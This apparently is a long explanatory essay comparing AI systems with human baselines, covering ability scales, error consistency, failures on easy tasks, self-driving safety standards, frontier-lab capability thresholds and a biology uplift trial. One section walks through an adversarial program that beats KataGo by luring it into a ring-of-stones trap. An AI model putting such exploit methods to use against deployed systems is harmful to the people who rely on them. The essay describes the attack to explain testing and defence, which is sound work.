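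The bases are only as accurate as the language models' estimates. To test these estimates, Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. A useful estimate should be more accurate than simply assuming that the whole sample does as well as the subgroup.

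On ICAR, a set of free reasoning tests, the estimates were off by three to four percentage points on average, compared with about seven for the raw subgroup rates. On PISA, they were off by nine to eleven points. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, asking a language model seems to have made it harder to tell which questions were difficult. The models' estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the raw rates, though the two figures don't come from exactly the same sample. The best two models did have a slightly smaller average error than the raw rates.

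Romero and colleagues divided the countries into two groups by how well the estimates worked. In a group with the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, the correlation was about 0.59. In a group with Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, no better than chance. They argue that the method's unreliability is systematic, since it gets worse as a country's culture or curriculum differs more from the English-speaking world. They may well be right, but this is a problem for a scale that refers to the whole world, because most people live outside the countries where the estimates worked.

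Going from a full sample to the world's population is also a bigger step than going from a subgroup to the full sample. All the PISA pupils were 15 and at school, while the world includes babies, people with dementia and adults who never went to school. No test with known answers covers this step. Including everyone also lowers the standard, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, because a machine can match the average of such a population more easily than the average of healthy, educated adults.

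Even so, rough estimates may be enough for some uses. If a scale's levels are wrong by the same factor for every test taker, it can still rank models against each other and against a group of people who took the same items. It is unreliable for claiming that a model is "above human level" in one ability and below it in another, because the errors may differ between abilities. Testing a stated group of people on a few dozen items for each ability would be a safer basis for that claim.

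### Is the list of abilities a human one?

Rating a system on each ability requires a list of abilities, and most such lists come from psychology. Zhou and colleagues started from an earlier list of 14, which drew on human psychology, studies of animals and AI research. They left out some human abilities, such as processing speed, that they found uninformative about machines. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the team chose its abilities in advance, assuming that all cognitive tasks share a moderate number of basic demands and that people, animals and machines may all have the corresponding abilities to some degree.

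This list is less human-centred than the abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but it includes only abilities that people have. The plant controller that reads ten thousand valves at once would get no credit for this, except perhaps under attention or volume. Researchers also disagree about which human abilities to include. Five of ADeLe's 18 scales cover knowledge, whereas *On the Measure of Intelligence* would leave knowledge out of tests of general ability and keep only the abilities that help a system learn new skills.

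Factor analysis can identify a list of abilities without researchers choosing it in advance. Researchers give many models many tests and look for groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. If the models that are good at arithmetic are also good at algebra, but no better than others at understanding stories, this suggests that one ability underlies the first two tests and another underlies the third. Psychologists developed much of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory this way.

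The results for models depend heavily on which models the researchers include. Zhou and colleagues mention two such analyses, published months apart, that found different factors. Developers replace whole generations of models within a year or two, whereas human populations change slowly. If a sample contains both tiny and huge models, the huge ones will probably be better at everything, and the analysis may find a single "general ability" that is really a measure of size.

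Changing one thing at a time may work better, and it is much easier with models than with people. Researchers could train several copies of a model that differ only in how much logic their training data contain. If logical and quantitative reasoning are separate abilities, as ADeLe treats them, extra training in logic should help much more with logic puzzles than with sums. If both improved equally, even when the sums required no logic, the list of abilities should probably combine them.

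Good predictions alone can't show that a list of abilities is right. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their 18 demands predicted success about as well as all 18 did. The other 12 may still help explain failures, but the predictions are little evidence that there are 18 separate abilities rather than six or ten.

Studies of animals suggest how to find an ability that is missing from the list. In the 1790s the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats still avoided obstacles but flew into them when he plugged their ears. Nobody could explain this until about 1940, when biologists showed that bats find their way by the echoes of their own calls. A list of human senses would have included sight and hearing, but it would not have led anyone to expect a blinded bat to avoid obstacles. Researchers could look for similar abilities in models by collecting test items that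 a model solves although its profile predicts failure, then changing these items one feature at a time until the model fails.

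## Failures that human experience does not predict

A model can also fail at items that look well within its abilities, because success at a harder task predicts success at an easier one less reliably for a model than for a person. An average score does not reveal this pattern, because it reflects how many items the model failed but not which ones.

### Same score, different mistakes

Suppose that a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They may have failed the same 20 questions or completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with error consistency, which is how far two test takers fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

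κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two test takers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 70% of the items,

κ = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

and if they agree on 90%,

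κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

| Out of 100 items | Both right | Only the person right | Only the model right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 70% agreement | 65 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 90% agreement | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.69 |

If a person and a model agree on 70% of the questions, the person can correct 15 of the model's 20 errors by working through the questions independently. If they agree on 90%, the person can correct only five. People can therefore catch more of a model's errors by redoing the work when those errors are unlike their own, although such errors are harder to anticipate.

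Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image classifiers. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ between two people was 0.331, but between people and ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, it was only 0.068. For CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain, the average κ with people was 0.066. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so the two networks shared far more of their mistakes than two people did.

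A low κ can partly reflect a difference in accuracy. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, and this gap alone limits κ to about 0.56. But on ordinary photographs, the networks were about as accurate as people, and the more accurate networks were less consistent with people. Only two people took part in that test. A high κ would not have proved that people and networks work alike, because different methods can produce the same errors.

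Some newer language models also share mistakes that most people don't make. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on puzzles that involve finding words that fit rules about their letters. About 84% of people found "illicit", while the models missed it 98% of the time. Puzzle difficulty was also more similar among the models than between any model and people, though the study measured the two similarities somewhat differently. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so a doctor who uses a second model to check the first may get the same mistake from both.

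### Are easy tasks safe?

Someone who wants to use a model safely might start with tasks that people find easy. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works. They gave 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 thousands of questions on addition, anagrams, the locations of cities, science, and office tasks such as changing a timetable. They used 15 wordings for each kind of question.

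They also surveyed people to estimate what percentage of the general population would fail each question. Unscrambling "efe" scored about 18 on this scale, "ngiotuq" about 50 and "elmtweoascnednkg" about 97. (The answers are "fee", "quoting" and "acknowledgements".)

How difficult people found a question predicted the models' errors fairly well, but there was almost no level of difficulty at which the models were reliably correct. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

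Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from cases where a model gave no real answer. Suppose an older model gets 40% of questions right, avoids 40% and gets 20% wrong, while a newer one gets 60% right, avoids 5% and gets 35% wrong. The newer model is more accurate, but it also gives users more wrong answers. The study found this pattern in all three families of models, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Many of the older models' non-answers were irrelevant text rather than deliberate refusals, but users could at least see that the models had failed.

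In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct and often accepted wrong ones, except on easy additions and many anagrams, which take little effort to check.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The 2024 study left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning, so its results may not apply to current models. In an online supplement, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the list doesn't show how often these models fail.

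More recent evidence suggests that how hard people find a problem still predicts models' errors, but only roughly. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a fairly small model, solved 47% of the puzzles where all three judgments were correct and 18% of those where all three were wrong. Human failure was a poor guide to the limits of a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles in that last group. The researchers looked through these puzzles but found no single reason for the model's success.

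*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven types of complicated sentence by difficulty, and found that larger models' rankings were generally closer to people's. The rankings differed mainly on sentences that lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which were harder for the models than the other types.

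*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of earlier studies of automatic grading, found that how well human graders agreed on an item did not reliably predict how well models matched their grades. But graders can disagree because a question is ambiguous, so their disagreement is a poor measure of how hard the item is.

Models can fail easy versions of puzzles they have no trouble solving in their harder, original form. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) turned well-known puzzles into trivial ones. For example, the puzzle about a farmer who has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river would become trivial if his boat could hold all three. The leading models of the time solved the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. They could solve differently worded problems that needed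 the same logic, so a lack of logic doesn't explain the failures.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a red herring to problems from a graduate economics exam lowered models' accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. The loss was largest on problems that the models themselves had rated as easy. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since a red herring can't lower the score on a problem that a model never solves. On problems that a model had solved at least half the time without the red herring, the average loss was about 21 points.

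Small changes in wording affect even strong models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires a model to succeed on ten similar versions of an instruction. For instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% and Qwen3-32B from 83% to 40%. If each version were an independent trial, GPT-5 would have managed only

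0.96^10 ≈ 66%

so its failures were concentrated in certain instructions. A tester can find such weak spots, whereas purely random failures could turn up anywhere.

The 2024 result about easy tasks therefore still seems to hold in a weaker form. Strong models fail less often on these tasks, but people still can't assume that a model will do a task correctly just because they find it easy. It is less clear whether current models are better at declining to answer when they don't know, because most of these results concern accuracy.

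### Predicting failures from training

Human experience gives little reason to expect that a red herring will hurt performance most on easy problems. McCoy, Yao and colleagues suggested in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that predictions start from what developers trained the system to do. Biologists already reason this way about animals. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and must find them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on hidden seeds.

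Because language models learn mainly by predicting text from the internet, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks with a fixed rule where likelihood should not matter. They also expected better results on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones.

"Embers of Autoregression" reports a test of GPT-4 on a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and the solver has to move each letter back. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

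The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, because people use it to hide spoilers and the answers to jokes. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the same message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Someone decoding by hand would find both versions equally tedious, so human difficulty does not predict GPT-4's failure on the second.

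A system can choose a wrong answer because it is more familiar than the right one. Suppose the letters in the cipher favour the correct sentence over a more familiar one by 20 to 1, but the familiar sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. A system that combines both kinds of evidence will prefer the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. Giving this much weight to how common a sentence is makes sense when someone mumbles on the telephone, but not when every letter of the message is clear.

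*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

On easier material, the gap in o1-preview's accuracy between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, though it wrote far more reasoning when using the second letters. The gap reappeared on harder material. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. A benchmark with only easy lists would have missed this weakness.

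Better instructions can also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) generated instructions that spelled out a strategy for the task, and these improved cipher decoding most for the rarer shifts. This may be because the instructions explained how to continue past the end of the alphabet.

McCoy and colleagues stated their predictions in advance and compared tasks of equal complexity. Otherwise a theory based on training, like an appeal to auxiliary factors, could explain almost any failure afterwards. Their analysis covered only next-word prediction, but developers now add a lot of other training, which the theory also needs to take into account. The predictions are also about the model on its own, and a model that can run code may decode every shift cipher equally well.

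### What people expect after one good answer

People often decide where to use a model after seeing only a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how they make this judgment. Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 types of task.

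For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes. For instance, people may think that if a model can answer college physics questions, it can also do elementary mathematics, but draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature, which would be a sensible way to judge a student.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can perform worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic, and its user notices this and gives it only arithmetic. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. After seeing it solve a few advanced problems, its user trusts it with all three kinds of problem, and a third of its answers are wrong.

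How much this matters depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that each user has 100 questions of each kind, that a correct answer is worth 1 and that a wrong one costs c. The results are

first model: 100

second model: 200 − 100c

so the second model is more useful if c is less than 1, and less useful if c is greater than 1. If a wrong answer costs 5, its total is −300.

The study found the same pattern when it combined the survey with real models' performance. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little. But when mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose for them, because people became overconfident in the models after a short interaction.

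The participants judged hypothetical models from single answers, and someone who has used the same model for months may judge it better. But developers replace models often, and what a user learns about one model's weaknesses may not apply to the next. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the best model is the one that lets people predict most reliably where it will succeed. A company choosing a model for high-stakes decisions could measure this by letting its staff try each model briefly, asking them which tasks they would give it, and scoring it on those tasks.

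### Programs that beat champions and lose to amateurs

Most of these failures are on tests where the model also makes ordinary mistakes. The board game Go is a more extreme case, because the best programs play far better than any person. Researchers trained a new program solely to beat one of them, KataGo. The new program won most of its games against KataGo but was weak enough for even amateur players to beat.

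The attacker won mainly by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then gradually surrounding the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it could no longer be saved. A strong amateur later learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help during the game.

In human Go, someone who regularly beats champions will almost certainly beat a club player. Here, KataGo could beat an ordinary amateur, the amateur could beat the attacker, and the attacker could beat KataGo. Victories over champions show how a program does against the moves that champions choose, but it may still play very badly in positions that no sensible opponent would aim for.

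Researchers tried to defend the program by training it on games with the trap, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and changing the type of neural network it used. Some of these defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers still found ways to win. Correcting one surprising failure is therefore little reason to expect that the others are gone, although a defence that works may still be possible.

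A fair objection is that the attacker needed a huge number of practice games against its target, far more than an ordinary opponent would ever play. People may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found, because nobody can play millions of games against an exact copy of a champion. The objection matters for a program that helps people practise Go, but it is less reassuring for one that detects fraud, because criminals have a good reason to keep trying until they find a trick that works, and can then reuse it.

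### Is machine ability jagged?

Many people describe AI ability as "jagged" because a system can do very well at one task and fail at another that seems easier or very similar. One reply is that it looks jagged only because people rank tasks by how hard humans find them. A person would look jagged too if tasks were ranked by how hard they are for a pocket calculator, because most people can describe a film they saw last week but few can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads.

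The choice of scale can make a profile look more or less uneven. When Romero and colleagues adjusted the ADeLe scales to make different abilities comparable, the profile of current AI was still uneven. Compared with people, it was further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities. But the adjusted scales also use people as the reference, so we can't tell from this result whether the unevenness would remain on scales that don't.

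A better test would order tasks by features that affect the model's performance, such as how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, how common the task is and how many steps it takes. Researchers would work out the order from one set of tasks, then use it to predict the model's success on new ones. They would have to fix the order before seeing the new results, since anyone can produce a smooth curve afterwards by putting the failed tasks last. If success fell smoothly along this order, the jaggedness would have come from ordering tasks by human difficulty. If failures were still scattered among tasks ranked as equally hard, the model's ability would be uneven even on a scale made for it.

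The cipher results support the reply because accuracy rises with the likelihood of the answer. The word puzzles give it some support, since models that agree about which puzzles are hard may share an order of difficulty that differs from people's. The economics exam shows that such an order may not be easy to find. The models identified the hardest problems, but otherwise their difficulty ratings were only weakly related to which problems they solved.

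The reply seems right about some simple tasks, but for most kinds of work nobody has yet shown an ordering of tasks that makes the jaggedness disappear. Meanwhile, people will keep choosing tasks for models by how hard the tasks are for humans, and a failure that surprises them does the same harm whichever explanation is correct.

### How to look for failures

Testers can look for such failures by starting with tasks the model does well and changing one demand at a time. *CogniLoad* (2025) uses logic puzzles whose length, difficulty and amount of irrelevant information can be set separately. On the shortest puzzles, DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 97% and OpenAI's o3 solved 99%. On puzzles five times as long, DeepSeek's model solved only 56%, while o3 solved 94%. Testing only short puzzles would have missed this difference, and if length and difficulty had changed together, testers could not have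 told which caused the drop.

The tester should also include many easy items, such as rare versions of common tasks, famous puzzles with an important detail changed, and simple questions with an irrelevant sentence added. A few dozen successes are not enough if failures would be serious. If a model gets 300 randomly chosen easy items right, its true failure rate on such items could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, a company that handles 10,000 such items a day would have about 100 mistakes daily.

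Each item needs several runs as well, because many models give different answers to the same question. A study of medical assessment, also called *Beyond accuracy*, ran twelve models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run. If a model fails on an item 10% of the time, a single run has only a 10% chance of revealing this, and three runs have a 27% chance. It takes 29 runs to reach 95%, since

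1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95

Few testers can afford a long series of runs for every item, but they could run all of them a few times and save the long series for items where failure would do the most harm. If someone could profit from making the system fail, the tester should also pay people to attack it, because ordinary use may not expose the weakness. KataGo could have played thousands of ordinary games without running into the trap.

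## Human performance as a safety requirement

Regulators usually have to decide whether to allow a machine before anyone knows all the ways it can fail. In road transport, several have adopted a human standard, under which a self-driving vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. Like a human baseline, this standard needs a stated reference population, because some people drive much more safely than others.

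### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim matters because even very safe self-driving taxis can increase deaths if they add traffic without replacing human drivers. If taxis half as dangerous per mile as other cars added 10% to traffic, deaths would rise by about 5%.

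The Department for Transport points out that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging human drivers. Its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which opened in June, contains ten draft principles. Most describe behaviour one could also ask of a person, such as obeying traffic laws and anticipating hazards. Two apply specifically to automated vehicles, which must stay within their design limits and suit the territory where they operate.

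The principles are not yet in force. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the department still had to analyse the responses in October, and Parliament must approve the final text. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) sets out a separate route for licensing self-driving passenger services.

The department considers its standard higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes skilled but careless drivers, as well as distracted or drunk ones. In 2022, the government's advisers on law reform discussed three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault in a crash, and the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but people disagreed about how much safer. When the previous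 government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to provide the data, some police records are unreliable, and crash statistics are available only after a vehicle is on the road. Assessors would instead look at how the vehicle behaves. British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for examiners, a standard that is much easier to check than the British phrase.

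Judging behaviour is practical, but a good test result is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's. A machine could drive well in traffic for 40 minutes and still drive into a flooded underpass, so examiners have to look for failures they would never check for in a person.

### Driver models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that take over driving within a motorway lane. It uses a simulated human driver to help decide which crashes such a system must avoid. If the simulated driver can avoid a crash, the crash counts as preventable. UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, offers two driver models as guidance.

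In the first model, a simulated driver reacts to a car cutting in from the next lane once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the driver's car by 7.6 metres per second every second.

Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 20 km/h cuts in, so the gap between them shrinks by 11.1 metres a second. By the time the simulated driver has matched the other car's speed, the gap has shrunk by

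11.1 × 1.15 + 6.2 + 5.1 ≈ 24 metres

The three terms are, in order, the distance lost before braking starts, while the brakes build up, and at full braking. A cut-in is therefore preventable at a gap of 30 metres but not at 20. A machine that started braking after 0.2 seconds would need a gap of only about 14 metres. UNECE expects that automated systems may prevent some crashes that people can't, but the human standard does not require them to.

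The second model anticipates risks and brakes gently at first. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a study of American volunteers. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and simulated what each model would have done. The first model typically braked half a second later than the driver, and crashed in three of the 34 events in which it reacted. The second model never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the driver. In one event, it braked for a car still two lanes away.

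Comparing the first model's three crashes with the drivers' record is slightly unfair, because the researchers had chosen events in which the driver avoided a crash. But only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so this probably made little difference. About two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that the group was more careful than average. A careful model should therefore have braked earlier than these drivers. The first model used the same delay however fast the other car moved sideways, and it crashed when the car moved quickly.

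A vehicle could therefore match the first model and still be dangerous. The second model could be too strict, because it may avoid a crash only because it has already braked for a small movement that a sensible person would ignore. Thirty-eight events of one type can't show how either model performs in general, but they do show that a model can be called competent and careful without being so.

### A driver who never looks away

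The driverless taxi company Waymo compares its cars with a simulated driver called NIEON, who is sober, alert and always watching the danger. No real person drives like this all the time because, as Waymo (2022) acknowledges, all drivers sometimes look away or lose concentration.

In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD, a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly estimates when a person would react. ReD also simulates how a driver revises their beliefs about what others will do, and whether they brake, swerve or do both. The simulated driver can also slow down before a situation becomes dangerous.

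An idealised driver can be much safer than an average one, even if both have the same skills. Suppose that drivers crash in 10% of emergencies when they are paying attention and in 70% when they are not, and that they are distracted in one emergency out of ten. Their average crash rate is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16%

A machine that crashes in 13% of the same emergencies is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than an attentive one.

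A machine that handles emergencies better than the attentive driver may still be less safe overall, so a test of emergency reactions can't replace a comparison of crashes per mile. If the driver crashes in 10% of emergencies and the machine in only 8%, but the machine gets into twice as many emergencies per mile, it will have 16 crashes for every 10 that the driver has.

Waymo also has an interest in the result, since it helped design the standard it uses to judge its own cars. It has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can check how ReD behaves in near-crashes. Those checks would give a regulator better evidence than the company's own description.

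### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo also compares its crash record with that of average drivers in the same cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (55 fewer) than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off.

These figures imply that average drivers would have had about 55/0.95 ≈ 58 serious crashes and that Waymo had about three. With three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction would be between 85% and 99% if the benchmark of 58 is right. Luck cannot plausibly explain a difference this large, so any serious dispute has to be about the benchmark.

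One objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Suppose they account for 5% of miles but 40% of serious crashes. The remaining drivers then have 60/95, or 63%, of the average crash rate, which lowers the benchmark from 58 crashes to about 37. Waymo's three crashes would still be 92% fewer, but the same correction would eliminate another company's claimed 30% advantage.

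Drivers don't report every minor crash to the police, which makes people look safer than they are. Roads also differ in how dangerous they are, which can distort the benchmark in either direction, so the human figures have to come from similar streets. The British draft requires comparison with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places and circumstances.

Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't depend on police reports. The Department for Transport cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than the overall driving population. But Waymo supplied the data, and neither comparison applies to other companies' cars.

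An average can also hide a greater danger to one group. In another study, covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. These results are reassuring, though a regulator would have to check the same groups again in a city with different roads.

Results for a single city can be too sparse to show whether an AI driver has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer crashes with injuries over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant reduction. But a typical driver would be expected to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as that driver would have a 30% chance of having no such crashes, since e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30.

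### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Deaths are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than people, we need a distance over which a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of no deaths:

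e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3.00/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. A single death raises that distance to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

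Showing that a fleet is safer than the average American driver would take about 275 million miles without a death, so Waymo's 271 million miles would be slightly too few even if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash. The comparison would also be rough, because the American average includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo drives mainly in cities. If careful drivers have half the average death rate, showing that the fleet is safer than they are would take twice the distance.

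Serious injuries can provide evidence much sooner than deaths. At the benchmark rate of 58 crashes in 271 million miles, a fleet would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is lower. This is good evidence about deaths if the same kinds of failure cause both. But a rare fault that usually kills would not show up in the injury figures first. Developers also keep changing the software, so a regulator has to judge how far results from earlier versions apply to the new one.

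### Doing a researcher's work, or doubling the pace

Driving has a legal standard and millions of human drivers to compare with. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have had to choose standards for more unusual risks. One such risk is that AI could speed up AI research so much that nobody has time to make the next models safe. The companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds at which a model needs extra protection.

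Some thresholds for this risk are defined by comparison with human work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to set one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework includes the ability to automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost.

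Other thresholds refer to AI's effect on the pace of progress. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has looked at whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for substantial acceleration. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes both kinds of threshold, since a model can reach it as a superhuman research scientist or by making a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

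A model can reach one kind of threshold without the other. Suppose that 80% of the time in a research project goes into programming, and that AI makes programming ten times faster but can't do anything else. The project now takes

0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28

of its former time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast, although the AI cannot do a researcher's job. On the other hand, an AI that fully replaces an entry-level researcher but is so expensive that a company can run only one copy adds just 0.2% to a staff of 500.

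Thresholds based on human equivalents are easier to test in advance than those based on effects, since a developer can give researchers and a model the same projects. A long time horizon on METR's tasks could be an early warning, though those tasks are cleaner than real research. A model's effect on the pace of progress is closer to the actual danger but harder to measure, because progress may also speed up when a company buys more chips, and no one can confirm a sustained doubling of the pace until it has gone on for months. A developer could use human-equivalent tasks to decide when to prepare and the expected effect to decide what to allow.

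### A control group in the laboratory

Safety evaluations for biological weapons need to measure how much AI helps people who lack expert training. Exam scores can't measure this, because someone may know the right procedure and still ruin the experiment. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks from virology. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

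About one novice in 20 did advanced laboratory work with AI, and about as many in the control group did it without. Had there been no control group, a reader might have credited the AI with those successes. The trial includes people so that researchers can measure the difference AI makes, not to set a standard that the AI has to meet.

Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about ten percentage points worse to seven points better, so AI might have doubled the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models available in mid-2025, but weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

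Comparisons with a control group can also miss gradual change if the group's tools keep improving. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 7% with one model, 10% with its successor and 14% with the next. Each model adds little to the previous one, but the last nearly triples the original rate. OpenAI's framework avoids this by measuring a model's help against a baseline of the tools available in 2021.

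### Ten thousand people, or ten thousand copies

Whether a machine is safe enough at some task depends partly on how its failures occur together, even if it is as safe as a careful person. Many people would say that matching a careful person is enough.

If 10,000 people each make a mistake on 1% of days, independently of one another, there will be about 100 mistakes a day. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from this average, is

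√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

Now replace them with 10,000 copies of one system that all fail on the same 1% of days. The average is still 100, but on most days there are no mistakes and on about one day in 100 there are 10,000. The standard deviation is

10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 995

Real copies see different inputs, so they won't always fail together. If n is the number of copies, p the chance of failure and ρ the correlation between any two copies' failures, the standard deviation is

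√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Correlation between failures | Average mistakes a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice in a test of a few copies, makes the standard deviation ten times larger.

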